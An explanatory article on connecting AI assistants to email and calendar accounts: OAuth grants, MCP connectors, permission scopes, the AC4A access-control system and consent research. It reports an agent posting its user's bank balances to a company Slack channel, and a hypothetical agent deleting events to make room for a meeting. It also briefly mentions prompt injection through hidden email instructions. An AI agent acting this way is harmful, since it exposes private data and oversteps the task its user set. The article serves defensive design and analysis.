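# AI assistants with access to personal email and calendars: permissions, consent, undo, records and use while driving

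## How an assistant is linked to an email or calendar account

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude began as chat programs that answered questions, but many people now also link them to their email and calendar. A linked assistant can search old messages for a booking reference, draft a reply, send it, or move an appointment. Engineers call an assistant an agent when it chooses its own steps, such as searching the calendar, finding a clash and proposing another time.

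Messages and appointments stay with the account provider, the company that hosts them (Google for Gmail and Google Calendar, Microsoft for Outlook, Apple for iCloud). The assistant's maker is usually a different company, so someone has to tell the provider that the assistant may have access, and how much. For a private account, that person is the account holder.

### The authorisation flow

Assistants usually connect to an email or calendar account through OAuth, a public standard that lets one service act in a user's account at another without handling the password. When the user presses "Connect" in the assistant, its software sends the user's browser to a page at the account provider with a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail or editing calendar events. The user signs in there, and the provider then shows a consent screen with the requested permissions.

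If the user presses "Allow", the provider sends the browser back to the assistant with a short code. The assistant's server exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that it uses to access the account. According to Google's guide for developers, the response containing the token also lists the scopes the user granted, because a user may accept some permissions and refuse others. Developers should compare that list with what their program needs and switch off the features that cannot work.

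From then on, the assistant attaches the token to every request it makes to the provider's programming interface, the commands that the provider accepts from other software. The provider's server checks that the token is genuine and unexpired and that its scopes cover the request, so a token for Google Calendar cannot be used to access Google Contacts.

Anyone who holds an access token can use it, which is a good reason to make it expire quickly. Google's access tokens last about an hour. So that the user doesn't have to sign in every hour, the assistant can also request a refresh token, which lasts much longer and is used only to obtain new access tokens. Google issues a refresh token only if the assistant requests "offline" access, meaning access while the user is away.

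The assistant never sees the password, because the user types it only on the provider's own page. The assistant holds a token that opens only what its scopes cover, whereas a password would open the whole account. The user can also cut off one assistant without changing the password or disturbing any other program. A thief who broke into the assistant maker's servers would find tokens rather than passwords. This would still be a serious theft, but the provider could cancel the tokens without users having to change their passwords.

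Apple's iCloud is an exception to the standard flow. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, users link iCloud Mail and Calendar with an app-specific password, which they create for one outside program. They keep their main Apple password private but still give the assistant's maker this separate one.

Google recommends that a program request each scope only when it needs it, for example by asking for calendar access when the user presses "Add to Calendar". ChatGPT instead asks for all its permissions at once. A user can choose fewer Google apps, but OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* says the user must then approve every permission for the apps that remain.

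### Why the grant outlives the conversation

Pressing "Allow" creates a grant, a standing permission that lasts until it expires or someone revokes it. The grant is between the account and the assistant's maker and does not depend on any conversation. If a user links a calendar to ask one question and then closes the chat, the grant remains in place. While the refresh token works, the assistant's servers can fetch a new access token when the user is away.

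ChatGPT can run a task each time a new message arrives in a linked Gmail account. OpenAI says users can stop this by pausing or deleting the task, or by disconnecting Gmail. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that people who deployed OAuth often assumed a user's interaction with a program would be fairly short, while an agent's task may run for a long time and need more permissions along the way.

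A user can end a grant by revoking it at the provider or disconnecting the account in the assistant. Google also cancels a refresh token that has gone unused for six months, and cancels one that covers Gmail when the user changes the account password. Each combination of account and program is limited to 100 refresh tokens, beyond which Google drops the oldest without warning. The developers' guide *Refresh Tokens* explains that the assistant gets no expiry date for its refresh token. The assistant detects that the grant has ended when a refresh fails, and must then send the user through the whole authorization flow again.

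Disconnecting an email or calendar account stops future access, but OpenAI does not automatically delete the conversations, saved files or memories that already contain material from the account.

### Connectors and the choice of a tool

A token gives the assistant access to an account. A connector is the software that links the assistant to the account and gives it a list of possible actions, known as tools. Most of the large assistants now use a common standard for connectors, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). By July 2026, the main MCP software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the maintainers' release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Claude's directory alone had over 950 MCP servers, which millions of people used every day, according to Anthropic's *Bringing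 MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

In MCP, the assistant's application is called the host and the connector is called a server. The host runs a small program, called a client, for each server to exchange messages with it. The client requests a list of the server's tools, which gives each tool's name, usually a description in ordinary language, and the fields it takes, with the type of each, such as text or number. Anthropic's *Google Calendar* connector has nine tools, including search_events, update_event, delete_event and suggest_time.

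The language model chooses which tool to use. The host gives it the user's request along with descriptions of the tools, and the model generates text piece by piece based on what it has received. Through training, it has learned to write a structured call when a tool would help, giving the tool's name and filling in the fields. Ordinary software then attaches the token to the call and sends it to the server. The result comes back to the model as text, and the model may then make another call or reply to the user.

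The model chooses a tool based on its reading of a description written by the connector's developer, so a vague or misleading description can lead it to the wrong tool. The protocol requires clients to treat a server's notes about a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they trust the server. Anthropic also warns its users that it cannot verify that tools in its directory will work as intended.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tools, describes them as "model-controlled" and says there should always be a person able to refuse a call. In a technical standard, "should" marks a recommendation, whereas the specification obliges servers to check inputs and control access. Whoever builds the assistant therefore largely decides whether it asks the user before sending an email, though a server can also pause its own tool mid-call to ask for confirmation.

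Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says a server must refuse any token that was not meant for it, so a restaurant-booking connector that obtained a calendar token could not simply pass it along. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server should refuse the call and name the missing scope, and the assistant can then send the user to a new consent screen. The assistant should request the old scopes along with the new one so that nothing already working breaks, but as a result grants tend to grow.

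Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed the standards in *AI Identity* and judged that OAuth works well for a single step of delegation, from a person to one assistant, but has no adequate means of tracing authority through a series of agents that hand work to one another.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user with a linked Google Calendar says, "Move my meeting with Tim to 7pm." The table shows how an assistant with Claude's calendar tools would handle the request. The details differ for other assistants.

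| Step | What happens | What decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearing | A speech model turns sound into words. "Tim" can come out as "Jim". Typing avoids this step. | Model interprets |
| Planning | The language model takes the sentence as a calendar change and sees that it must find the event first. It writes a search_events call for "Tim", with a range of dates that the user never gave. | Model interprets |
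| Leave to read | The host looks up the user's setting and either runs the search or asks. | Fixed software, and the user if it asks |
| Search | The provider checks token and scope, then returns the matching events. | Fixed software |
| Choice of event | The model picks one of the results, or asks the user which one. | Model interprets |
| New time | The model works out the date, the time zone and the new end of the meeting, and writes an update_event call. | Model interprets |
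| Leave to change | The host looks up the setting for changes and either runs the call or shows an approval step, a pause in which the user must accept this action. | Usually fixed software, and the user if it asks |
| Update | The provider checks the token again, checks that the date is in a valid form, and writes the new time into the calendar. | Fixed software |
| Reply | The model reads the result and tells the user what it has done. | Model interprets |

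The provider's fixed checks can confirm that the assistant is allowed to change an event, but not that it has chosen the right one. For example, a user might have lunch with Tim on Tuesday and a budget review with Tim and five colleagues on Thursday. If the user asks to move the lunch to 7pm and the assistant tries to move the budget review instead, Google's server will accept the request, because the token is valid, its scope covers editing, the event exists and 7pm is a valid time.

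If the model writes a date in the wrong format, the server returns an error with an explanation. Under MCP, clients should pass such errors to the model so that it can correct the mistake and try again. But a correctly formatted request for 7pm on the wrong day produces no such error. Only the user knows which meeting they meant, and the approval step is their last chance to check the model's choice before the change is made.

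The final reply also warrants some caution, since the model writes it from whatever result it received. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* advises users to check the mailbox before repeating an action whose outcome is unclear, because the action may have changed something even if the user saw an error or an interrupted answer.

### The grant, the settings and the single approval

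Users see similar-looking permission requests in several places. They grant access through the account provider, and this grant limits what the assistant can do. The assistant's settings determine when it asks before using that access. An approval covers one action, such as sending a specific email to two specific people.

In ChatGPT, the setting for when the assistant must ask permission is separate from its access to the account. The user can choose "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" or, for some apps and accounts, "Allow all actions". None of these gives ChatGPT access it did not already have, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* states that changing the setting does not revoke access. A user who switches to "Always ask" will be asked more often, but the access granted at Google or Microsoft remains until the user disconnects the account or revokes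 access at the provider.

A ChatGPT approval card can offer "Allow once" beside "Allow low-risk actions" and, on some personal accounts, "Always allow". "Allow once" approves only the current request, while the other two also change how ChatGPT handles later requests. Because the buttons appear together, a user in a hurry may change a standing setting while thinking they have approved a single email.

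When a user links Claude to Gmail, Google's consent screen mentions permission to send email, which may alarm someone who only wants summaries. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that Claude asks before sending each message by default, except in Auto mode, where an automated check decides which actions need the user's approval and can miss risky ones. The requirement to ask first comes from Anthropic's settings, not from the permission granted on Google's screen.

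### What assistants could do in December 2026

By December 2026 the leading assistants could do much more than read email and calendars. According to an earlier Anthropic help page, Claude could not create or modify emails or calendar events. According to the current page, it can search, read, draft, send, reply to and forward emails in Gmail, and create, change and delete events in Google Calendar. The Gmail connector also has a tool for creating mail filters, which keep sorting messages after the assistant has finished.

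ChatGPT's abilities vary with the account. OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* describes the Gmail link as a way to find messages and draft replies, and the Google Calendar link as a way to check availability and create events. In a June post that TheWinCentral reproduced, OpenAI announced that users of the web version could send emails without leaving the conversation. The calendar permission also goes beyond creating events. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reported that it allows writing to the entries themselves as well as reading them. With Outlook, ChatGPT can read mail and calendars, and it can send messages and move events where Microsoft's permissions and any workplace settings allow. Links to iCloud followed on 27 October and let ChatGPT find emails and update events.

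xAI offers much the same for its assistant Grok, which can send and forward Gmail messages and create, update or delete calendar events once the write tools are on. Google's workplace assistant, Gemini Enterprise, creates events and notifies the guests, and sends Gmail messages if an administrator has set that up, according to Google Cloud's *Extend the assistant with actions*.

These abilities depend on the connector as much as on the model. In Google's example for its own Gmail connector, a user asks for an email to a colleague and gets a draft in the drafts folder, to review and send from Gmail. Claude can send email through Anthropic's connector, but the same model would stop at the draft if it followed Google's example.

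Voice is the newest way to use a linked account. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT's voice mode became able to use linked accounts on 23 September, on phones and the web. Users can now ask aloud for a calendar change, but if the change needs approval, OpenAI directs them to the on-screen controls.

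## What the assistant should be able to read and change

An assistant that looks for a free hour next week needs access to the times when the user is busy. It doesn't need access to the reasons or permission to change anything. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that a program should have only the access its task requires.

Least privilege protects users from an assistant's mistakes as well as from attackers. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to find room for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting other events. If the user had only let it read the calendar, the deletion would have failed, even if nobody had foreseen that the agent would misread the request. But least privilege can't prevent a wrong choice among permitted actions, such as moving the wrong meeting.

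### What a user can grant

How closely the assistant's access can match its task depends on the scopes the account provider offers. Google lists 14 for Gmail and 20 for Google Calendar, and the table gives the main ones. Its Microsoft column shows the nearest permission for an Outlook account. These permissions come from Nylas' *Microsoft OAuth scopes for email and calendar*, the reference page *MailboxSettings.ReadWrite*, and the documentation of Automation Anywhere, another company whose software connects to Microsoft accounts. A dash means that no permission in that column is a close match.

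| Google scope | What it permits | Nearest Microsoft permission | What the user grants along with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gmail.labels | See and edit the mailbox's labels | — | Very little. Filing a message under a label needs gmail.modify |
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, such as sender and subject, but not the body | — | A record of who writes to the user, and about what |
| gmail.readonly | Read all messages and settings | Mail.Read | Booking references and password-reset links alike |
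| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send email | Mail.ReadWrite for drafts, Mail.Send for sending | Both a private draft and a message to anyone |
| gmail.send | Send email | Mail.Send | Any text to any recipient |
| gmail.modify | Read, write, send and file email, without permanent deletion | Mail.ReadWrite with Mail.Send | Sending, even if the task is only to add labels |
| gmail.settings.basic | See and change settings and filters | MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | Filters that act on all future mail |
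| mail.google.com | Read, write, send and permanently delete all email | Mail.ReadWrite with Mail.Send | Deletion that bypasses the trash |
| calendar.freebusy | See when the user is available | Calendars.Read | Nothing more on Google. Calendars.Read also shows the events |
| calendar.events.readonly | View events on all the user's calendars | Calendars.Read | Medical appointments as well as work meetings |
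| calendar.events.owned | See, create, change and delete events on calendars the user owns | Calendars.ReadWrite | Both a private reminder and a meeting with fifty guests |
| calendar.events | View and edit events on all the user's calendars | Calendars.ReadWrite | Events on calendars that other people share with the user |
| calendar.app.created | Create new calendars and manage the events on them | — | No access to the user's existing events |
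| calendar | See, edit, share and permanently delete all calendars | Calendars.ReadWrite | The loss or exposure of a whole calendar |

Neither Gmail nor Outlook has a permission for drafting alone. Gmail's permission for drafts also allows sending. Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite permission does not allow sending, according to Automation Anywhere, but it lets an assistant read, change and delete everything in the mailbox, which Gmail's drafting permission does not. A user who wants only drafts therefore risks an unwanted email being sent on Gmail, or damage to existing mail on Outlook.

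A connector that only drafts email still needs an access token that allows sending. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a tool that only creates Gmail drafts, but Google's setup instructions for the connector ask for gmail.readonly and gmail.compose, and gmail.compose also allows sending. The user therefore relies on the connector's code not to send the drafts.

The scheduling company Cronofy has had to explain a similar mismatch to its customers, who see on Google's consent screen that it will be able to permanently delete their calendars. Cronofy needs the full calendar scope to create calendars and to set an event's web address, and that scope also permits deletion. Cronofy states that it has no code that could delete a calendar. Customers have to trust this claim, and a thief with the token could still delete their calendars using other code.

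Some scopes fit common tasks well. An assistant that only looks for free time can work with calendar.freebusy. One that draws up a training plan could use calendar.app.created to put the sessions on a separate calendar, where a mistake wouldn't affect the user's work meetings.

### Is read-only access safe?

An assistant with read-only access can't damage the account itself. A token with only gmail.readonly can't delete a message or send a reply, whatever the model outputs. Concluding that read-only access is harmless in general requires further assumptions, which are much less certain.

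Permission to read email can give an assistant power outside the mailbox. Many websites email a reset link to a user who has forgotten a password, then treat whoever opens the link as the account holder. Others email a one-time code. xAI's *Use the computer and apps*, part of the documentation for Grok Bot, a service that runs agents on a cloud computer, presents the agent's ability to read these codes from the user's Gmail or Outlook account as a convenience. This helps a user who asked the agent to sign in, but the same access would also work for a sign-in the user never wanted. An agent that has a web browser and can read the inbox may be able to get into every account that uses that inbox to recover a password.

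Users who give an assistant access to their email risk other people's information as well as their own. An inbox may hold the user's test results and bank statements, but also a friend's account of a divorce or a colleague's salary, and neither the friend nor the colleague chose the assistant. Hiding the body of each message gives only limited protection, because a subject line and the name of an oncology clinic can reveal a good deal by themselves.

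Google applies stricter checks to programs that can read Gmail than to those that can only send it. It divides Gmail scopes, the permissions a program can request, into non-sensitive, sensitive and restricted, with the strictest requirements for the last group. It classes gmail.readonly and gmail.metadata as restricted, but gmail.send as sensitive. Developers who store or transmit restricted data on servers must undergo a security assessment.

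What the assistant reads may not stay in the user's email or calendar. An assistant with no other tools sends the text to its maker's servers and back to the user, but one that can also post messages or fill in web forms can send it anywhere those tools reach. An attacker might cause this by hiding instructions in an email (prompt injection), but it can also happen through an ordinary mistake.

### How Shane Mac's bank balances reached Slack

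On 7 October, Tangermann (2026) reported such a mistake in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, based on posts by the tech founder and investor Shane Mac. Mac said a Grok Bot agent had posted his personal bank balances under his own name in his company's executive channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The message, a "monthly financial audit", listed payments on his cards and itemised the costs of a home gym he was building in a barn, including septic tank drains. When Mac complained, the agent replied that it was checking the channel and would delete the message if it was still there.

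Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, linked the leak to Mac's agents sharing one cloud computer. xAI's documentation describes this arrangement, in which all the agents on a user's account share files, browser sign-ins, command-line credentials and connectors. An October version of the page said of the connectors, "Their availability is not isolated to one Bot." The Slack connector posts as the person who connected it, in any channel where that person can post, which would explain why the audit appeared to come from Mac.

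The evidence is Mac's own posts and screenshots, so it is hard to say exactly which steps the agent took. But the sharing of connections that xAI describes was enough to make the leak possible. Each permission was reasonable on its own. A finance agent has to see the balances, and another agent may have good reason to post on Slack. Because the connections belonged to the account rather than to a particular agent, the finance agent could do both. Under least privilege, it would have had the bank connection and a way to report to Mac alone.

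xAI does take other precautions. Each user's computer runs on separate hardware, and the tokens for connected apps stay on another system, so the agents can use a connector without ever holding its token. This makes the tokens harder to steal, but it doesn't settle which agent may use which connector. For a mailbox that one agent should not use, xAI's advice is to disconnect Gmail, which also takes it away from all the others.

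Read-only access is safest when the assistant has no browser and can send information only to the user. Before linking an inbox, users may want to check what else the assistant is connected to.

### Which changes matter most

The risk of a change depends mainly on how many people it affects and how soon the user would notice a mistake. Labelling email is the least risky because it rearranges only the user's own mailbox, and the worst likely result is a bill filed where the user won't look for it. Writing a draft is a little riskier because a hurried user may send it without reading it properly, but nobody else sees it until then.

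If the assistant edits an event with no guests, the user can miss an appointment and may not notice until it is too late. Editing an event with guests also changes other people's plans and may send them all a notification. An email can go to anyone, including people unconnected with the task. It carries the user's name, and the recipient may pay an invoice or cancel a trip because of it before the user knows it exists.

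Moving a message to the trash is usually less serious than sending one, because the user has time to notice, but permanent deletion can be worse than a misdirected email, especially if the mailbox held the only copy of a contract. Google tells developers to request its broadest Gmail scope only if their program needs to permanently delete messages without moving them to the trash first, as narrower scopes cover every other action.

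Permission to change forwarding rules should rank among the riskiest an assistant can have. A forwarding rule can disclose more than a single misdirected email because it sends out every matching message that arrives until somebody finds the rule. It also keeps working after the user disconnects the assistant, because it is stored in the mailbox.

Google lets only workplace administrators use the scope for sensitive mail settings, including who can manage a user's mail. But the gmail.settings.basic scope covers ordinary filters, which can forward messages to an address that the account holder has already confirmed. In newer instructions for its Gmail connector, Google says that only the tool that creates filters requires this scope. Developers can therefore leave out both the tool and the scope, which seems the better default for most assistants.

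The scopes do not match this ranking. An assistant that files receipts needs gmail.modify, which also permits sending. An assistant that adds a dentist's appointment needs a calendar scope that treats an event with no guests the same as one with fifty. The assistant's own settings therefore have to distinguish minor changes from serious ones.

### Why scopes fit tasks badly

Permission scopes divide an account by kind of data, but people usually ask for something involving a month, a person or a conversation. Moving lunch with Tim to 7pm changes one event, but the narrowest Google scope that lets an outside assistant make the change, calendar.events.owned, also lets it edit or delete every other event on every calendar the user owns. If the user asks what the landlord wrote about the deposit, the answer is in one email thread, but gmail.readonly lets the assistant read the whole mailbox.

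Google already has a few permissions that match the task more closely, but they are for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail or Google Calendar. One calendar scope lets an add-on edit the event that the user opens, so the user chooses which event it can reach. An outside assistant can't rely on the user to open the right item. It often has to search before it knows which message it needs, so reading is harder to restrict than editing. Still, limiting its access to the landlord's address or to the past year would keep most of the mailbox out of the search.

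Google has separate permissions for reading and editing, and for seeing availability and seeing the events themselves. Sharma and Grossman therefore overstate the case for email and calendars when they describe current agents as having either full access to a service's programming interface or none. But their complaint holds for finer limits, since none of the scopes in the table can restrict an assistant to messages or events from a single month, such as June.

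### AC4A, a permission for one month

Sharma and Grossman, computer scientists at the University of Washington, published AC4A (Access Control for Agents) in March 2026. The software intercepts an agent's requests and checks them against permissions that can be as narrow as a single day.

Each permission combines an action with a resource. For a calendar, the resources form a tree of years, months and days, and permission for a branch covers everything beneath it. Permission to read the calendar for June 2026 looks like this:

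Year(2026)::Month(June), read

A question mark stands for any value, so Year(?)::Month(January) means every January. The calendar's developer decides which actions exist. In the suggested version, "read" shows events, "create" adds them, and "write" changes or deletes existing ones. An agent with only "create" can add a meeting but can't change or delete existing ones.

When the agent makes a request, a permission function written by the calendar's developer works out which permissions it needs, using the type of request and the dates in it. AC4A then subtracts what the user has granted. Written formally, it starts with R₀ = {need} and takes the granted permissions for the same action, g₁, g₂ and so on, one at a time:

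Rᵢ = the union of difference(r, gᵢ) over every r in Rᵢ₋₁

The developer also supplies the difference function, which returns the part of r that permission gᵢ does not cover. The request goes through only if nothing remains at the end. If a request needs several actions, each must pass the test separately, so permission to read can't make up for a missing permission to write.

If the agent asks to read the calendar from 1 January to 15 February and the user has granted access only to January, AC4A blocks the request and shows the user that access to 1–15 February is missing. A developer may choose to round up and require access to all of February. This will sometimes block a legitimate request, but it won't expose dates that the user has not granted.

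The researchers demonstrated AC4A with Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. When they asked an agent to find free time in June 2026, AC4A blocked the request until they granted read access for June. That access did not let the agent check July or add an event on 29 June. Later the agent could search for flights but could not book flight DL 1847 until it had permission to create that particular booking. AC4A then stopped it from reading the credit card details.

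Some agents view web pages and click on them instead of using a programming interface. For these agents, AC4A uses a configuration file that links parts of a page, such as the calendar grid or the Save button, to the permissions they require. It covers the forbidden parts with dark boxes before the agent sees the page, and checks again whenever the page or the permissions change. In the demonstration, the June grid became visible after the researchers granted access, while July and the Save button stayed blocked. The same permissions apply to both routes, so an agent that can't get July through the programming interface can't see it in a browser either. One weakness is that anything missing from the configuration file stays visible.

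The other demonstration used tic-tac-toe, with AC4A protecting the history of earlier games. In both cases the researchers set the permissions by hand and deliberately triggered the forbidden requests. AC4A blocked those requests, but the researchers did not measure how often it would interrupt useful work or whether ordinary users would choose sensible permissions. Neither demonstration involved an email account. A tree organised by date suits a request about June, but a request about Tim would need one organised by guest or email thread.

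Sharma and Grossman consider maintaining the permission functions and configuration files the main practical limitation. They wrote a working file for Outlook Calendar without help from Microsoft, but a redesign of the page could break it. AC4A also cannot check the developer's work. If a permission function reports that a request needs only January when the request also reads part of February, AC4A allows the extra days. Even with a correct function, an agent that may see only this week can learn about next week from an event marked "weekly".

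Permissions in AC4A last until someone removes them. If a user lets an agent write to a certain day so that it can move one event, the agent could later use the same permission to delete another event on that day. Permissions that expire after one use would help, though someone would have to decide when a use is complete. AC4A checks requests on their way to the provider but doesn't narrow the access that the provider's token grants, so it protects the user only if the agent can't bypass it.

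### Other places to set the limit

The provider could limit access by issuing a token for a single task, so that a stolen token would be of little use. Google's access tokens are already short-lived, but they cover the full scope until they expire, so a single-task token would also need a narrower scope. Either someone would have to approve each task or software would have to issue the tokens automatically. If software issued them, much would depend on how it distinguished proper tasks from improper ones.

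Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, carry structured details of what a program wants to do (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*). For a calendar, the details could include the dates and the action, so the user could approve "read June 2026" on the consent screen. The provider would have to support such requests, and the Gmail and Calendar permissions that Google lists are all fixed scopes.

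Runtime authorisation checks each action when the agent attempts it. AC4A works this way, and Sharma and Grossman compare it with two similar systems, Progent and Conseca. In Progent, developers write rules for each tool, for example that the email tool may write only to certain recipients. Developers must repeat these rules for every tool that reaches the same data, whereas AC4A attaches the permission to the data once. In Conseca, a separate language model writes a new policy for each request, and ordinary software enforces it. The model receives the user's request but not the contents of web pages or other untrusted material, so text planted there can't influence the policy.

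Zhu and Wang deal with access that an agent acquires while working, such as a new account or credential. In one of their examples, an agent is allowed to spend twenty dollars on a read-only cloud computer. The payment is correct, but the computer arrives with administrator rights. Their system would quarantine the computer until it had checked what the computer could do. In their own tests, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. These were prepared cases and did not involve email, but a one-time code in an inbox raises much the same problem, because an agent that reads it gains access that the original grant did not cover.

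Their system can also express rules about combinations, such as letting an agent read sensitive data or publish to the outside world, but not both. Such a rule would have stopped Mac's finance agent. A bank or an email provider could hardly enforce it with scopes, because it doesn't know that the same agent is also connected to Slack. The assistant's maker does know, so it is the natural party to enforce the rule.

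### What finer permissions cost the user

In the AC4A demonstration, booking one flight required at least four permissions: to read the calendar for June, to read flight information, to book the chosen flight and to read the credit card. With broad scopes, the user presses Allow once for each account and doesn't have to think about it again. Google tells developers that users more readily grant access to limited, clearly described scopes, which suggests that narrower requests could make people more willing to link an account. But this advice is about a single consent screen, not a series of questions in the middle of a task.

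AC4A offers four ways of handling a blocked request. In "Ask" mode, the agent asks the user for the missing permission. In "Skip" mode, it looks for a way around the blocked data or asks how to proceed. In "Infer" mode, a language model writes the permission for the user to approve. In "YOLO" mode, the model writes the permission and puts it into effect without approval. Sharma and Grossman say "YOLO" offers no security beyond a log of what happened. Even "Infer" carries some risk, since an attacker might manipulate the model, and a tired user might approve whatever it proposes.

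They did not test the four modes on users, so we don't yet know from this work how many questions people would tolerate. Meanwhile, without adding any questions, assistant makers could give each agent its own connections, use calendar.freebusy when the task is only to find a time, and leave out mail filters unless the user asks for them. They could also limit searches to the past year by default and ask only when a task needs older mail.

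## What the account holder can consent to, and what only others can

An assistant can connect to an account only after somebody presses "Allow". European data-protection law sets conditions for when that counts as consent, and they are a useful test outside Europe too. But other people wrote much of what is in an inbox, and the account holder can't consent on their behalf.

### What makes consent valid

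The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action (text reproduced by the University of Minho). Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it (European Data Protection Board, 2026). Companies can also process data on other legal grounds, such as carrying out a contract, so pressing "Allow" is not always consent in the legal sense.

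To give informed consent, a user must know who is responsible for the data, what kind of data it is, what it will be used for, and that consent can be withdrawn. A typical consent screen covers the first two points fairly well by naming the program and listing the permissions. It is less clear about how the data will be used. Permission to read all email lets the assistant open every message, but what it does with the text depends on its maker's policies and on requests the user hasn't made yet.

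Consent is also supposed to be specific, but a user who links Gmail to find one booking reference usually grants the same access as one who wants every message summarized.

Whether consent is freely given depends partly on whether a service insists on data it doesn't need. Someone who refuses to link an inbox loses little, because they can still use ChatGPT for other things. The choice is less free for a user who wants only drafts, because Gmail doesn't offer a permission that lets an assistant write drafts but not send them.

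Consent screens come closest to meeting this condition, because users can revoke a grant in just a few clicks. But they first have to remember that the grant exists.

### Do people understand what they allow?

Researchers had doubts about permission screens long before AI assistants arrived. Early work on Android phones found that a third of apps had more permissions than they needed, and in a later survey 80% of users wanted to deny at least one permission. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) summarised this history in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, then surveyed 432 people. Of these, 214 returned to install a browser extension that listed the programs linked to their Google account.

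Of the 143 participants with at least one linked program, 49% had not known that one or more of these programs could access their account data. A third couldn't remember authorising at least one of them. Of the 95 returning participants who had earlier said they had never granted such access or were unsure, 52 had granted it. About four in five rarely or never reviewed their linked programs.

Some participants trusted a program because they trusted Google. One wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google." Participants also worried more about programs seeing their personal details than about access to their email or calendar, which would usually reveal much more. The participants were younger than the general population, and some may have exaggerated how careful they were.

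*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) reports an experiment that tested whether understanding a privacy policy changes people's decision to agree to it. Participants took a quiz about the policy. Among those who were free to consent whatever their score, 96.9% of the people who passed agreed, and so did 97.3% of those who failed. A company that records a "yes" therefore learns almost nothing about whether the user understood the policy. The people who passed may still have had good reasons to agree.

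The survey in *OAuthHub* (2026) is more encouraging. Between 91% and 97% of participants understood that the usual permissions requested by Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability gave full access to the data in question. Over 40% were more likely to refuse these broad requests than narrower ones. People can evidently understand a clear request when a researcher asks them to think about it, but in daily life they see the same screen while trying to do something else.

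AI assistants make the decision harder because nobody knows at the start which data a future task will need. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share with which tools. Participants often allowed too much or too little. No single default would suit all of them. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses data from this study, found that few requests got the same answer from everyone, and that one person might share their location with one app but not another.

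Wu and colleagues nevertheless found enough regularity in people's decisions to train a model that predicted them with 85.1% accuracy. The model could spare users many questions, but it would get about one decision in seven wrong. A prediction is also not an affirmative action by the user, so it would be hard to call it consent under the GDPR's definition.

When people can choose, they seem reluctant to give permission in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Before the day began, 35 of them set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. For access to private information, 23 chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and only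 2 chose "allow". But when the assistant asked those 23 people whether it could read their private messages, 17 agreed, although the task did not require it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of people who work in software, found that even these professionals had an incomplete picture of agents, which they understood mainly through what they could see on the screen. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. An account holder who links an inbox has therefore not agreed to everything the assistant could do with it.

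### Allowing the calendar but refusing the email

Granular consent lets a user accept some permissions and refuse others. In the example from Google's *How to handle granular permissions*, a program asks for email and calendar access, and the user grants only calendar access. Google shows checkboxes when a program requests several permissions, or one permission along with the user's basic sign-in details. If the program requests one permission alone, the user can only accept or refuse.

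Users can't always use the checkboxes to grant only some permissions. Developers may have to turn the checkboxes on for programs registered before 2019, and programs that a workplace administrator has marked as trusted can be exempt. When Balash and colleagues checked in September 2021, three years after Google proposed the change, Dropbox and Zoom still made users grant every permission or none. A program can also require users to grant every permission it requests, as ChatGPT does.

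Google tells developers not to ask again for a refused permission until the user clearly wants a feature that needs it. Otherwise a user who refused access to email might see the same request every time they opened the calendar and eventually give in.

Google advises developers to request each permission only when a task needs it. This also makes consent more specific, because the purpose is more obvious during the task than at installation. Google advises developers to explain why they need a permission before showing the consent screen, and says its own research found that such explanations increase trust.

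Consent should also expire, since someone who linked an inbox two years ago may have forgotten doing so. Google cancels a refresh token after six months without use, which cuts off abandoned programs but not an assistant that still summarises the inbox every morning for a user who no longer reads the summaries. Balash and colleagues suggested asking users to approve access again, perhaps once a year, which seems little to ask when the access covers a whole mailbox. After seeing their own lists of linked apps, 95% of participants wanted a reminder at least that often.

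### Permission that works while the user is away

Some permissions are useful because they let a task run while the user is away. In Google Workspace Studio, a tool for building automated tasks, the user authorises each type of step once. According to Google, the task can then schedule an event or write a draft "even when you aren't actively signed in". Google says each step gets only the permissions it needs, but the step for drafting a new email includes permission to send.

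Users can limit ChatGPT's Gmail tasks by sender or subject. If a user shares such a task with a colleague, the colleague has to connect their own Gmail account, so they don't get access to the first user's inbox.

Background access covers messages that nobody has written yet. A user who sets up a daily email summary in June can't know that a friend will write about a serious diagnosis in September. Limiting the summary to certain senders would exclude many such messages and bring the permission closer to what the user had in mind.

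### Clockwise and the grants it left behind

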